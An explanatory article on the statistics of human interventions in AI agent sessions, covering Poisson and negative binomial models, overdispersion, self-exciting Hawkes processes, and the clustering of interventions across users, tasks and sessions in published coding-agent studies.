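# Clustering and overdispersion of human interventions across tasks, users and sessions

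## Counting interventions and the Poisson model

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or filling in web forms, while a person watches or checks the result afterwards. An intervention occurs when that person interrupts the agent, corrects it or takes over from it. Developers count interventions to gauge reliability because they expect people to step in less often when an agent works well. But interventions tend to cluster. When a few hard tasks, demanding users or troubled sessions account for most of them, the average describes few users well and the usual error bar around it is too narrow.

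Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's own staff averaged 5.4 human interventions per session with its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2025 and 3.3 in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and Anthropic concludes that its staff need to intervene less often. That may be true, but the averages alone don't show whether everyone intervened a little less or a few people who used to interrupt constantly stopped doing so.

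### Interventions, exposure and rates

A session is one continuous piece of work by a user with an agent, and it consists of turns. Each turn begins with a request from the user and ends when the agent stops or the user stops it. Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which an intervention could have occurred, measured in turns, sessions, hours or (for a self-driving car) miles. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the exposure.

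A rate is an average count, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1. Rose, Geist and Bruschettini (2025), in *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis*, give the example of premature infants who averaged 8.4 episodes of low blood oxygen per hour. They advise readers of any count to ask which events it covers, in whom, and over what time or space.

An agent's intervention rate depends heavily on the unit of exposure and at least as much on which events count as interventions. If users split their work into shorter sessions, interventions per session will fall even if the agent goes wrong as often per turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, and its results show how much the choice of event matters. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the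 agent mid-work in 4.5% of turns. A language model labelled about 46% of turns as "pushback", in which users corrected the agent after it had finished, rejected its work or reported a failure. Counting only interruptions gives fewer than 5 interventions per 100 turns, but including pushback raises the count to about 50.

Web agents raise a further difficulty because the user often does part of the task by hand. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) count an unbroken stretch of steps under human control as one intervention, so five clicks in a row count once. They then divide the number of interventions by all actions, including the human's. Suppose two users each take over once, after ten actions by the agent, and one does two steps by hand while the other does twenty. The frequency is 1 in 12 for the shorter takeover but only 1 in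 30 for the longer one. Neither convention is wrong, but readers need to know how a rate was defined to interpret it.

### The Poisson model

Once the events and the exposure are fixed, the simplest model for the count comes from the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. It rests on three assumptions:

- Interventions occur singly, never two at the same instant.
- They occur at a constant rate, λ per unit of exposure.
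- They occur independently, so that one intervention makes the next neither more nor less likely.

We can divide an exposure of length T into n very thin slices. Interventions occur one at a time, so a thin enough slice contains either one or none. The rate is constant, so every slice has the same probability of containing one, p = λT/n, and the mean count in a slice is p. A count of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the mean of the square is also p. The variance (the mean of the square minus the square of the mean) is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p).

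Now add up the slices. Means always add, which gives n × p = λT for the whole exposure. Variances add only if the slices are independent, and here the third assumption comes in:

variance = n × p(1 − p) = λT × (1 − λT/n)

As the slices get thinner, n grows without limit and the term λT/n approaches zero, leaving a variance of λT. The variance of a count under the Poisson model therefore equals its mean, and the model has no separate parameter for adjusting it. Counts whose variance exceeds their mean are overdispersed, and the model cannot account for the excess.

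The same assumptions yield the full set of probabilities. The proof in MIT's *2.12.1 Postulates of a Poisson Process*, a textbook page, extends the exposure by a tiny amount h and asks how the count could have reached m by the end. Either all m interventions had already happened and the extra stretch added none, or m − 1 had happened and the extra stretch added one. Writing P(m, T) for the probability of m interventions in exposure T, and leaving out terms that shrink faster than h:

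P(m, T + h) = P(m, T) × (1 − λh) + P(m − 1, T) × λh

Subtracting P(m, T) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero turns this into a differential equation, in which P(m, T) changes at the rate λ × [P(m − 1, T) − P(m, T)]. For m = 0 there is no earlier count to come from, and the solution is e^(−λT). Feeding that into the equation for m = 1, then m = 2 and so on gives the Poisson distribution:

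P(m, T) = (λT)^m × e^(−λT) / m!

If sessions average one intervention each, the Poisson formula predicts that 37% will have none, 37% one, 18% two and 8% three or more.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray if someone collected the data afresh in the same way. It is the standard deviation of the estimate, which is the square root of its variance. For a Poisson count the variance is λT. Nobody knows λ, but the observed number of interventions, N, is itself an estimate of λT, so the standard deviation of the count is about √N. Dividing the count by the exposure, which is a fixed number, divides the standard deviation too:

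standard error of the rate = √N / T

The CDC, the US public health agency, uses this formula for death rates, with the number of deaths as N and the population as T. The error as a fraction of the rate is 1/√N, which is about 10% for 100 interventions and 5% for 400. This relative error doesn't depend on the number of sessions, so 25 interventions give an error of 20% whether they come from 1,000 sessions or 50.

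The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above, because 95% of the area under a normal, bell-shaped curve lies within that distance of the centre. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers report standard errors for tests of language models and build intervals from them in this way. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value, on average, if analysts computed many of them from valid models. It is therefore a mistake to say that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside any single interval. If the model is not valid, the 95% figure does not hold even in the long run.

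How badly the Poisson model fails depends on which assumption is violated and by how much. Kegler (2007), in *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality*, tested the first assumption, that events occur singly, by simulating violent incidents that sometimes killed more than one person. When 5% of incidents had two victims, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94% of the time, a negligible shortfall. When 30% had two to four victims, coverage fell to between 85% and 87%. Intervention logs can violate this assumption too. If a user stops an agent and then corrects it three times over the same misunderstanding, the log contains four entries for one problem.

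### Twenty users and 200 interventions

Consider an invented record of a coding agent. Twenty users have had ten sessions each, and in those 200 sessions they intervened 200 times.

| Users | Interventions per user | Rate per session | Group total | Share of all interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 6.0 | 120 | 60% |
| 6 | 10 | 1.0 | 60 | 30% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 16 | 8% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 2% |

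The mean is 200/200, or 1.00 intervention per session. The Poisson standard error is √200/200 = 0.071, and the 95% confidence interval is 1.00 ± 1.96 × 0.071, or 0.86 to 1.14. The bell curve is a good approximation for a count this large, but not for one of the users with a single intervention, whose interval would run from −0.10 to 0.30 per session even though a rate can't be negative. Kegler calculates the interval on the logarithm of the rate, which keeps it above zero. For the whole record, this method gives 0.87 to 1.15, which is nearly the same.

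The mean of about one intervention per session, give or take 14%, is a fair description of only six of the 20 users. Two others step in six times per session and account for 60% of all interventions. The remaining twelve rarely step in, and the median user's rate is 0.2 interventions per session, a fifth of the mean. Those twelve users had only 20 interventions in 120 sessions, so at least 100 sessions in the record had none. The Poisson model with a mean of 1 predicts about 74 such sessions.

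Chance cannot explain the differences between users. If all twenty shared a rate of 1.00 interventions per session, each user's count over ten sessions would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. The probability of a count of 2 or below would be about 0.3%, yet twelve of the twenty users had counts that low. The probability of a count of 60 or more would be less than 10⁻²⁶.

The Poisson model's assumption of a constant rate fails because users differ. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (Chen, Röver and colleagues, 2026) analyses asthma trials, where patients' differing baseline risks can likewise make the counts vary more than a Poisson model allows.

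How this failure affects the error bar depends on what the mean is supposed to estimate. Suppose that each user has a steady rate and that interventions are independent given that rate. The total count is then still Poisson, even if the users' rates differ, because a sum of independent Poisson counts is Poisson. The standard error of 0.071 is therefore valid for estimating what these same twenty people would average over another ten sessions each.

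Developers usually want to know how the agent will do with users in general, of whom these twenty are a sample. A different sample might have included one heavy user or three. Replacing one of the two heavy users with a median user lowers the total to 142 interventions, or 0.71 per session. Replacing a median user with a third heavy one raises it to 258, or 1.29 per session. Either change, which involves only one user in twenty, moves the mean outside the interval. The Poisson formula treats the record as 200 interventions scattered over 200 interchangeable sessions, so it doesn't account for variation in which users are sampled.

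Published averages seldom come with a breakdown by user, but sometimes they come with a median, which can hint at overdispersion. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of an agent system working on financial software, counts an intervention whenever a human must steer, correct or guide the workflow. It reports a mean of 2.9 interventions per request and a median of 2. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.9 has a median of 3, so the lower observed median suggests that a minority of requests took many interventions. In a small sample, this difference could also be due to chance.

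### Spread, correlation and extremes

A lopsided record raises three separate questions that people tend to conflate: how variable the counts are, how correlated they are, and how extreme the largest are. A record can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

Variability is how widely the counts spread around their mean, regardless of which users they come from. If the developer shuffled the intervention counts from 200 sessions and dealt ten to each user, the spread across sessions would stay the same, but the correlation within users would disappear. One session with a heavy user would no longer help predict that user's other nine. This correlation determines how much an extra session from the same user adds to what the developer already knows. Ignoring it can make the standard error much too small. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing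 for the grouping tripled the standard error.

Correlation also doesn't require any user to be extreme. If ten of the users intervened an average of 0.5 times per session and the other ten 1.5 times, the total would still be 200 and each user's sessions would still resemble one another, but no user would account for more than 7.5% of the interventions.

A few huge counts could also dominate the total, however much data the developer collects. This can happen when the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. The invented record is almost no help in judging whether it is, because both of its heavy users have 60 interventions. Two equal counts are too little to tell whether the next heavy user would have 70 or 700.

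## Why interventions cluster

The invented record doesn't show why two of the twenty users intervened six times per session. At least five mechanisms could explain this, and each needs a different remedy.

### Five mechanisms

The two heavy users may have given the agent harder work. A coding agent that renames variables all day will rarely need help, while one that migrates an old database may need it every few minutes. If each user sticks to one kind of work, differences between tasks will look like differences between people.

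Users also have different thresholds for stepping in. Suppose the agent makes ten questionable choices in every session. A user who objects to six will intervene six times as often as a user who objects to one, even though the agent behaved the same way for both.

Some causes affect many sessions at once. If a developer ships a faulty release, or a shopping site changes the login page that a web agent relies on, users with nothing else in common will start intervening on the same day. Recruiting more users won't average this out, because they will all encounter the same fault.

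One error can also trigger others. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file. The output of that edit then misleads the agent's next diagnosis. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies similar chains in self-driving cars, where a noisy camera image can make the detection software miss a vehicle and so corrupt the car's map of its surroundings. The paper calls an error "primary" if it arises within a component and "propagated" if faulty input triggered it. Error records don't carry these labels, so analysts have to infer which errors belong to a chain.

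A user's correction can also start a chain if the agent misunderstands it, or it can end one. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which outside feedback, some of it written by people, helped models repair code.

Finally, a single problem can produce several log entries. For example, a user may correct the agent repeatedly over one misunderstanding, which looks in the log like a series of errors even though the agent made only one.

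### Munitions workers and "accident proneness"

Statisticians first studied this problem in factory accidents. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) analysed five weeks of accidents among almost 650 women who made 6-inch explosive shells in Britain during the First World War.

| Accidents per woman | Women observed | Poisson model | Negative binomial model |
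|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The mean number of accidents per woman was 0.47 and the variance was 0.69, so the index of dispersion (variance divided by mean) was about 1.5. Twenty-six women had three or more accidents, compared with eight under the Poisson model, and more women than predicted had none.

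Greenwood and Yule considered two explanations. An accident might change a worker's later risk, or the workers might have had different risks from the start. They solved the equations for changing risk, but the solution took too much arithmetic to be of much practical use. To model unequal risks, they gave each worker her own constant Poisson rate and assumed that the rates followed a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over the positive numbers. This produces the negative binomial model in the last column, which fits much better. They chose the gamma curve for convenience. They expected both explanations to apply in real life.

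Others were less cautious. Haight (2001), in *Accident Proneness*, recounts how people came to call a worker's individual accident rate her "accident proneness", and how the term spread to newspapers and, by 1938, to hearings in the US House of Representatives. Psychologists spent some thirty years devising tests to identify accident-prone people, but none correlated strongly with accident records.

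A small share of sessions can account for all the interventions even if every session has the same underlying rate. If that rate were 0.1 interventions per session, about 90% of sessions would have none and the other 10% would account for all of them. Accident data show the same effect. Popular accounts often argued that a small share of drivers had a large share of the accidents. Haight calls this the "Great Percentage Fallacy" and repeats a counterexample from a 1956 paper by Moore. Britain had about 6 million licensed drivers in 1952, and at most 200,000 of them had an accident that injured someone. So about 3% of drivers had all the injury accidents that year, and in an average hour 25 drivers had all of them. The shorter the period, the more concentrated the accidents look, even if every driver is equally safe.

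A better test is whether the people with the most accidents in one period also have the most in the next. Haight describes a 1952 study by Adelstein of men who coupled and moved wagons on the South African railways. Those with the most accidents in their first year did not have a significantly higher rate than the rest over the next three years. Among the 122 men with eleven years of records, Adelstein found stronger evidence of lasting differences but thought they mattered little in practice compared with chance. According to *Born to Be a Risky Driver?*, later researchers reject the idea that a few "rotten apples" cause most accidents but broadly accept that personality and cognitive ability make some people more likely to have them.

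A developer who finds that a few users made most of the interventions in March should therefore check whether the same users intervened most in April. Chance was easy to rule out in the invented record, but it is harder to rule out with most real counts, which are much smaller.

### The same counts from different causes

Even after ruling out chance, a developer can't tell from the distribution of counts which mechanism produced the clustering. Neyman (1979), in *Some memorable incidents in probabilistic/statistical studies*, recalls running into this problem in the early 1950s while studying accidents among London bus drivers. In Greenwood and Yule's model, drivers differ in risk from the start, and an accident has no effect on later ones. George Pólya had proposed a model in which all drivers start with the same risk and each accident changes the chance of another. Both models yield the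 negative binomial distribution, though Neyman had expected their distributions to differ enough for the data to decide between them.

As Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016) explain in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data*, statisticians distinguished "true" contagion, in which one event leads to others, from "apparent" contagion, in which unequal risks make events bunch together. The mathematician William Feller pointed out in 1943 that the two can produce exactly the same distribution, so a good fit to the negative binomial model is no evidence for one over the other.

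*Methods of Discrimination Among Stochastic Models of the Negative Binomial Distribution* (Rockhold and Kilpatrick, 1981) describes a third way this distribution can arise. The paper examines repeated illnesses, which may come in spells, with several episodes per spell. An intervention log with several entries per problem has the same structure.

We can see all three routes at work in sessions of equal length that average one intervention each:

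- **Unequal fixed rates:** each session has its own constant rate. The rates average 1 and follow an exponential distribution, which is a special case of the gamma.
- **Triggering:** every session starts at a rate of 0.693, and each intervention raises the rate by another 0.693.
- **Several entries per problem:** problems occur at a constant rate of 0.693 in every session. A problem produces one log entry 72% of the time, two entries 18% of the time, three 6% of the time and more in the remaining 4%.

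In each case, 50% of sessions have no interventions, 25% have one, 12.5% have two, and the share halves with each additional intervention. The variance is 2, twice the mean of 1.

The triggering case is easy to check for the smallest counts. Write r for the starting rate, whose exact value is the natural logarithm of 2. The probability of no intervention is e^(−r), which is 1/2. For exactly one intervention, at time s, the session must run at rate r until s and then pass without incident at rate 2r until it ends at time 1. Adding up over all possible values of s gives:

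∫₀¹ r × e^(−rs) × e^(−2r(1 − s)) ds = e^(−r) − e^(−2r) = 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4

### Evidence that separates the mechanisms

Rockhold and Kilpatrick separate the three routes by splitting the period of observation in half. Applied to the sessions above, their formulas give:

| Mechanism | Mean, first half | Mean, second half | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal fixed rates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
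| Triggering | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Several entries per problem | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If rates differ between sessions, a session with many interventions in its first half will tend to have many in its second. Triggering produces the same correlation, but it also makes interventions more frequent as the session goes on. If interventions cluster only because each problem produces several entries, and all the entries for a problem fall close together, the first half doesn't help predict the second.

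A rise in the intervention rate during a session doesn't prove that interventions trigger one another, because users may leave the hardest part of a job until last. Triggering doesn't always produce a rise either. Rockhold and Kilpatrick describe another process, also due to Pólya, in which each event raises the rate and the passage of time lowers it. Their tests can't distinguish this process from one in which users have different fixed rates. An observer who doesn't know a user's fixed rate should raise their estimate of it after each intervention and lower it as time passes without one. If the fixed rates follow a gamma distribution, this estimate changes exactly as the rate does in Pólya's process, so watching more sessions of this kind won't show which process is producing the interventions.

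An experiment can test whether a session's history causes later interventions by changing the history while keeping the user and task the same. In one experiment that Yan and colleagues cite, researchers inserted mistaken steps into a model's context, and its accuracy on later steps fell. This happened in models of different sizes, but not in the tested versions that reason before they answer. A developer could run a similar test by restarting a random half of sessions after the first intervention, keeping the finished work but clearing the agent's context. If the restarted sessions then need fewer interventions than the others, something in the old context was probably causing problems.

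Separating the effects of users from those of tasks takes repeated measurement. One session with a user who intervenes often can't show whether the person or the task was demanding, but twenty sessions on varied tasks might. Some users may still always choose harder tasks, so assigning tasks at random is better because no user then gets systematically harder ones. Randomization also helps measure the effect of a new release. If a random half of users receive the new version first, the developer can compare the two halves on the same day and with the same outside tools.

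### Self-exciting processes

The usual model for triggering is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Seismologists use it for earthquakes, which set off aftershocks. Its central quantity is the intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment, which depends on what has already happened. Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A new method for augmenting short time series*, use a version in which the effect of each event fades exponentially:

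λ(t) = μ + Σ a × e^(−d(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background intensity, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all interventions before time t. Each intervention raises the intensity by a, and d sets how quickly the increase fades. If a is zero, this is the ordinary Poisson model.

Each intervention directly triggers a/d further interventions on average, which is its effect added up over all later time. This average is the branching ratio, n. Those interventions each trigger n more on average, so a single background intervention leads to an expected total of 1 + n + n² + …, or 1/(1 − n), including itself. The long-run rate is therefore μ/(1 − n). If n is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the process has no stable average.

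Suppose an agent has a background intensity of 0.5 interventions per hour. Each intervention raises the intensity by 3 per hour, and this increase decays at a rate of d = 6 per hour. The branching ratio is 3/6 = 0.5, and the long-run rate is 0.5/(1 − 0.5), or 1 intervention per hour. Half of all interventions are triggered by earlier ones.

After a long quiet period, an intervention raises the intensity from 0.5 to 3.5 per hour. The intensity falls to 0.5 + 3 × e^(−1) = 1.6 after ten minutes and to 0.65 after half an hour. If a second intervention occurs at ten minutes, the intensity jumps to 4.6. Over long periods, the index of dispersion of a Hawkes process is 1/(1 − n)², which is 4 here, so the correct standard error is twice the Poisson one.

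Estimating the branching ratio, n, takes more events than most sessions contain. Utkarsh and colleagues, who study pain episodes in sickle cell disease, simulated Hawkes processes and found that a standard model-selection criterion often favoured the Poisson model when the series was short. In another simulation, pooling ten series of 30 events each settled the choice. They pool only series with similar gaps between events. Interventions need the same precaution because heavy users' interventions come close together even without triggering, so fitting a single Hawkes model to users with very different rates would exaggerate n.

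### Incident history in agent logs

Yan and colleagues tested whether an agent's earlier errors help predict its later ones. They distinguished errors about the state of a project, such as reporting that a setup step is missing when it is there, from errors of action, such as trying to open a file at the wrong path. An error of either type can make later errors of both types more likely.

One of their two datasets is a set of 163 coding-agent sessions from five software projects, in which reviewers had labelled the errors. The researchers compared a Hawkes model with a Poisson model that accounted for project, error type and session age. On 78 held-out sessions containing 52 errors, the Hawkes model better predicted when errors occurred. Its log-likelihood was higher by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), equivalent to giving each observed error a probability about 21% higher.

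The other dataset has 950 runs of agents on multi-step tasks with conflicting goals, and 270 of the 9,017 decisions were failures. History improved the prediction by 4.2 log-likelihood units per 1,000 decisions, or about 15% per failure.

History therefore improves the forecast, but the gains are modest and the researchers describe the analyses as exploratory. The results also don't establish that errors trigger more errors. If some sessions in a project were harder than others, early errors would indicate a hard session and improve the forecast without causing later errors. This is Feller's problem again, and the experiments with inserted mistakes are better evidence of triggering. The analyses also track agent errors rather than interventions, and people may overlook an error or intervene without one.

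Yan and colleagues used simulation to study the question in their title. They assumed that the effect of an error fades with time, that the supervisor notices every error at once, and that human checking makes errors less likely to trigger more errors but leaves the background rate unchanged. They then trained a program to decide when a human should take over and when to hand control back. In runs that started under the agent's control, the human was in charge for 0.9% of the time when triggering was at half its standard strength, 46% at standard strength and 74% at one and a half times that strength. If errors trigger one another, a recent burst is a reason to take over even if the work looks fine now.

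### Matching the remedy to the mechanism

| Mechanism | Evidence to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal tasks | Different users step in on the same tasks | Improve the agent on that type of task |
| Different thresholds | A user steps in often even on randomly assigned tasks | Adapt to the user, for example by asking before large changes |
| Shared cause | Rates jump for many users on the same day | Roll back the release or repair the tool |
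| Triggering | Rates fall after a restart with a cleared context | Stop failing sessions early and restart them |
| Several entries per problem | Entries minutes apart concern the same mistake | Count them as one intervention |

A remedy for the wrong cause can be useless or even harmful. In the Hawkes example, restarting the agent after every intervention would halve the rate, from 1 per hour to 0.5, if each restart removed the effect of earlier errors. If an exacting user had produced the same rate without any triggering, restarts would not reduce it, and each one would make the agent lose track of what the user had told it.

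A high intervention rate may also reflect a careful supervisor. Yan and colleagues varied how burdensome human control was in their simulation while keeping the agent the same. As the burden rose, the share of time the human was in charge fell from 76% to 14%, and errors rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run. This follows largely from the assumption that checking weakens triggering, but it shows that more human involvement can go with fewer errors. Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt it in more turns than newcomers do, possibly because they are better at spotting trouble.

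Comparing intervention rates can make the worse agent look better. Suppose one agent makes 10 mistakes per 100 turns and its user catches 8 of them, while another makes 20 and its user catches 6. The second agent makes twice as many mistakes but has the lower intervention rate. To avoid this, a developer can have the same people supervise both agents, or ask reviewers to label every mistake in a sample of sessions, whether or not a user intervened.

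## What records of coding and web agents show

Distinguishing the mechanisms requires records that identify the user, task and session behind each intervention. Companies and researchers have published several large studies of such records since late 2025. These studies mostly report averages, but some of their figures show clustering, especially between sessions on the same project.

### What each study counts

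In its autonomy study, Anthropic used its model Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 Claude Code interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step by hand, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. So at least 19% of interruptions may not reflect a mistake by the agent.

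The SWE-chat logs come from developers who installed a recording tool made by the company Entire.io. The logs mark interruptions, but identifying pushback requires judgement, so Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label it. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model agreed with them 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback. The label also covers users who change the requirements midway, even if the agent did exactly what they first asked.

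In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted episodes of "misalignment", meaning breakdowns that a user's correction or pushback made visible. Each episode counts once, however many prompts the user writes about it. They gathered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (stores of a project's code and its history), with 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had published with their code. A language model read each session and listed candidate episodes. A second pass discarded 46% of the candidates as unsupported, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remainder to be genuine.

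In an earlier study, *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) labelled 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in code editors such as Cursor. One label, "alignment correction", covers messages that redirect the agent when its output runs but isn't what the user wanted.

| What counts as one event | Records | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The user stops the agent mid-turn | Claude Code, public use | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
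| The user stops the agent mid-turn | SWE-chat, Claude Code sessions | 4.5% of turns |
| A prompt corrects or rejects the work or reports a failure | SWE-chat, Claude Code sessions | 46% of turns |
| A breakdown draws a correction or pushback | Command-line agents | 5.1 per 100 turns |
| A breakdown draws a correction or pushback | Agents in code editors | 13.2 per 100 turns |
| A message redirects output that runs but misses the user's intent | Agents in code editors | 7.2% of messages |

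Pushback in SWE-chat is nine times as frequent as breakdowns with command-line agents, even though about 70% of the command-line sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Stricter screening of breakdowns explains some of the gap, and so do problems that take several prompts to fix. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) examines one developer's log of 195 prompts, including nine consecutive ones about a single defect. Seven briefly reported that the problem persisted, one described it precisely, and the last reported that it was gone. The first eight would count as eight interventions if each prompt were counted, but as one if each problem were. A second defect took eleven prompts, so the two defects together took up about a tenth of the log.

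The number of turns is uncertain too. *RealSWE* (2026), which analyses requests from SWE-chat, points out that users didn't write every prompt logged under their names. Automated prompts add turns but aren't interventions, so they lower the apparent intervention rate, especially for users who automate heavily. Baumann and colleagues removed data that seemed to come from bots, but such filters can miss some.

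### Long sessions and troubled projects

Sessions vary so much in length that interventions per session would be overdispersed even if every turn had the same chance of an intervention. In *Programming by Chat*, the median session had 3 user messages, the mean was 6.5 and the longest had 156. At the overall correction rate of 7.2%, the expected number of corrections would be 0.2 for a three-message session and 11 for the longest.

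Longer sessions also had a higher rate. Corrections made up 7.85% of messages in sessions with four or more messages and 3.41% in shorter ones. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two, so the longer sessions must contain about 86% of all messages:

0.86 × 7.85% + 0.14 × 3.41% = 7.2%

The longer sessions, 42% of the total, therefore had 86% of the messages and about 93% of the corrections. Most of this concentration comes from session length, but sessions are long partly because they go wrong, since each correction is itself a message.

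Clustering also extends across sessions. In the larger study, Tang and colleagues looked at consecutive sessions in the same repository. After a session with at least one breakdown, the next session had one 51.9% of the time. After a session without any, the figure was 33.6%. If the share of sessions with a breakdown, p, stays steady from one session to the next, these two figures determine it:

p = 0.519 × p + 0.336 × (1 − p), so p = 0.41

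The study found 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions, an average of 0.78 per session. A Poisson model with that mean predicts at least one breakdown in 54% of sessions, compared with the 41% calculated here. Sessions with at least one breakdown therefore averaged 1.9, compared with 1.4 under the model. This is overdispersion, though unequal session lengths account for some of it. The correlation between neighbouring sessions is 0.18, the difference between 51.9% and 33.6%.

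The kinds of fault that recur are a clue to the cause. Tang and colleagues compared neighbouring sessions that both had breakdowns. Malformed commands and similar execution errors were 4.1 times as common as usual if the previous session also had them. The equivalent figure for faulty code was 1.6. In one of the study's examples, the agent joined commands using syntax the user's command-line program didn't accept. An agent could repeat that error in every session on the same machine, whatever the task, until someone gave it the right instructions.

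But differences between people could produce much of the same pattern. In *Programming by Chat*, 67% of repositories had only one contributor, so differences between projects are often also differences between people. Tools could matter too, because breakdowns were 2.6 times as frequent per turn in code editors as on the command line, and a project that always uses one tool will keep that tool's rate. The session-level data that Tang and colleagues have released could be used to compare the correlation between adjacent sessions with the correlation between sessions twenty apart. If the two are the same, a lasting difference between people, projects or tools is the likelier cause. If the correlation is weaker between distant sessions, the trouble was probably temporary, such as a difficult week on one feature.

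### Differences between users

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers tend to approve each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users more often let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In line with this, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

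However, the chart compares users at different levels of experience, and many newcomers never become experienced users. Suppose half of newcomers interrupt in 1% of turns and the other half in 9%, giving an average of 5%. If everyone in the first half stops using the agent, the average rises to 9%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same people over time would distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

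The error bars on this chart may be too narrow. Anthropic used Wilson intervals, which are confidence intervals for percentages that work well even near zero. A standard Wilson interval treats every turn as independent and equally likely to be interrupted. Anthropic calculated the rates turn by turn and mentions no adjustment for turns from the same user.

An invented sample shows how much this could matter. Say 1,000 experienced users contribute 200 turns each, and half of them interrupt in 18% of turns while the other half never do. The overall rate is 9%. With 200,000 supposedly independent turns, the margin of error is:

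1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 200,000) = 0.13 percentage points

But the sample contains only 1,000 people, and another sample might include more people who interrupt. Allowing for this gives a margin of 0.57 points, more than four times as wide. Recording more turns from the same people would barely reduce the margin. Researchers usually account for this clustering with cluster-robust standard errors.

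For a separate report on coding expertise, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions per person. With so few sessions per person, correlation between a user's sessions usually has little effect on the error bars, although turns within a session can still resemble one another.

SWE-chat has the opposite structure, with almost 18,000 sessions from only 589 users, or about 30 each. That makes it better for studying whether people differ consistently. Baumann and colleagues had a language model assign each session to a type of user, such as an "expert nitpicker" who corrects details while keeping a stable goal. On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions matched that user's most common type. This overstates consistency, because the 22% of users with only one session match by definition. If the average counts every user equally, excluding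 them lowers it to about 67%. That figure is still inflated, because a user with two sessions can't score below 50%.

A few people can also supply much of the data. While collecting sessions for *Programming by Chat*, Tang and colleagues found one developer with 2,474 files, most of them backup copies. Removing the duplicates left 444 sessions, still about 34 times the average per developer. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) covers over 36,000 sessions with the coding agent OpenHands from 15,000 users, the vast majority of whom contributed only one. If 80% of users contributed one session each, the other 3,000 would account for 24,000 sessions, two-thirds of the total, and an average over sessions would mostly reflect those 3,000 users.

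### Averages that fell

Anthropic reported that its internal average fell from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, but it did not give a standard deviation, a median or the number of sessions. Many different changes could have produced this fall. For example, if everyone had the same number of sessions, the August average would be 5.4 if 10% of staff averaged 30 interventions per session and the rest averaged 2.7. If the first group then dropped to 9, the overall average would fall to 3.3 with no change for the other 90% of staff.

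The doubled success rate is also inconclusive, because it applies only to the hardest of four task categories, as judged by Claude, and Anthropic gives no separate intervention average for that category. Staff may also have changed what they used the agent for between August and December.

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that helps misbehaving coding agents recover. In a live test against a comparison group, engineers' interventions per session fell by 4.2%, with a p-value of 0.014 (the probability of a difference at least this large if the system had no effect and the statistical model were correct). That p-value implies a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the analysis treated sessions by the same engineer as independent, the true standard error could be larger. An increase of about 26% would raise the p-value above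 the conventional 0.05 threshold.

### Hard tasks and dominant repositories

Anthropic found that people interrupted Claude Code more often on more complex tasks, based on 500,000 sessions. The agent's requests for clarification rose even faster with complexity, and were more than twice as frequent on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This supports the idea that differences between tasks cause clustering, but Anthropic suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who interrupt more anyway.

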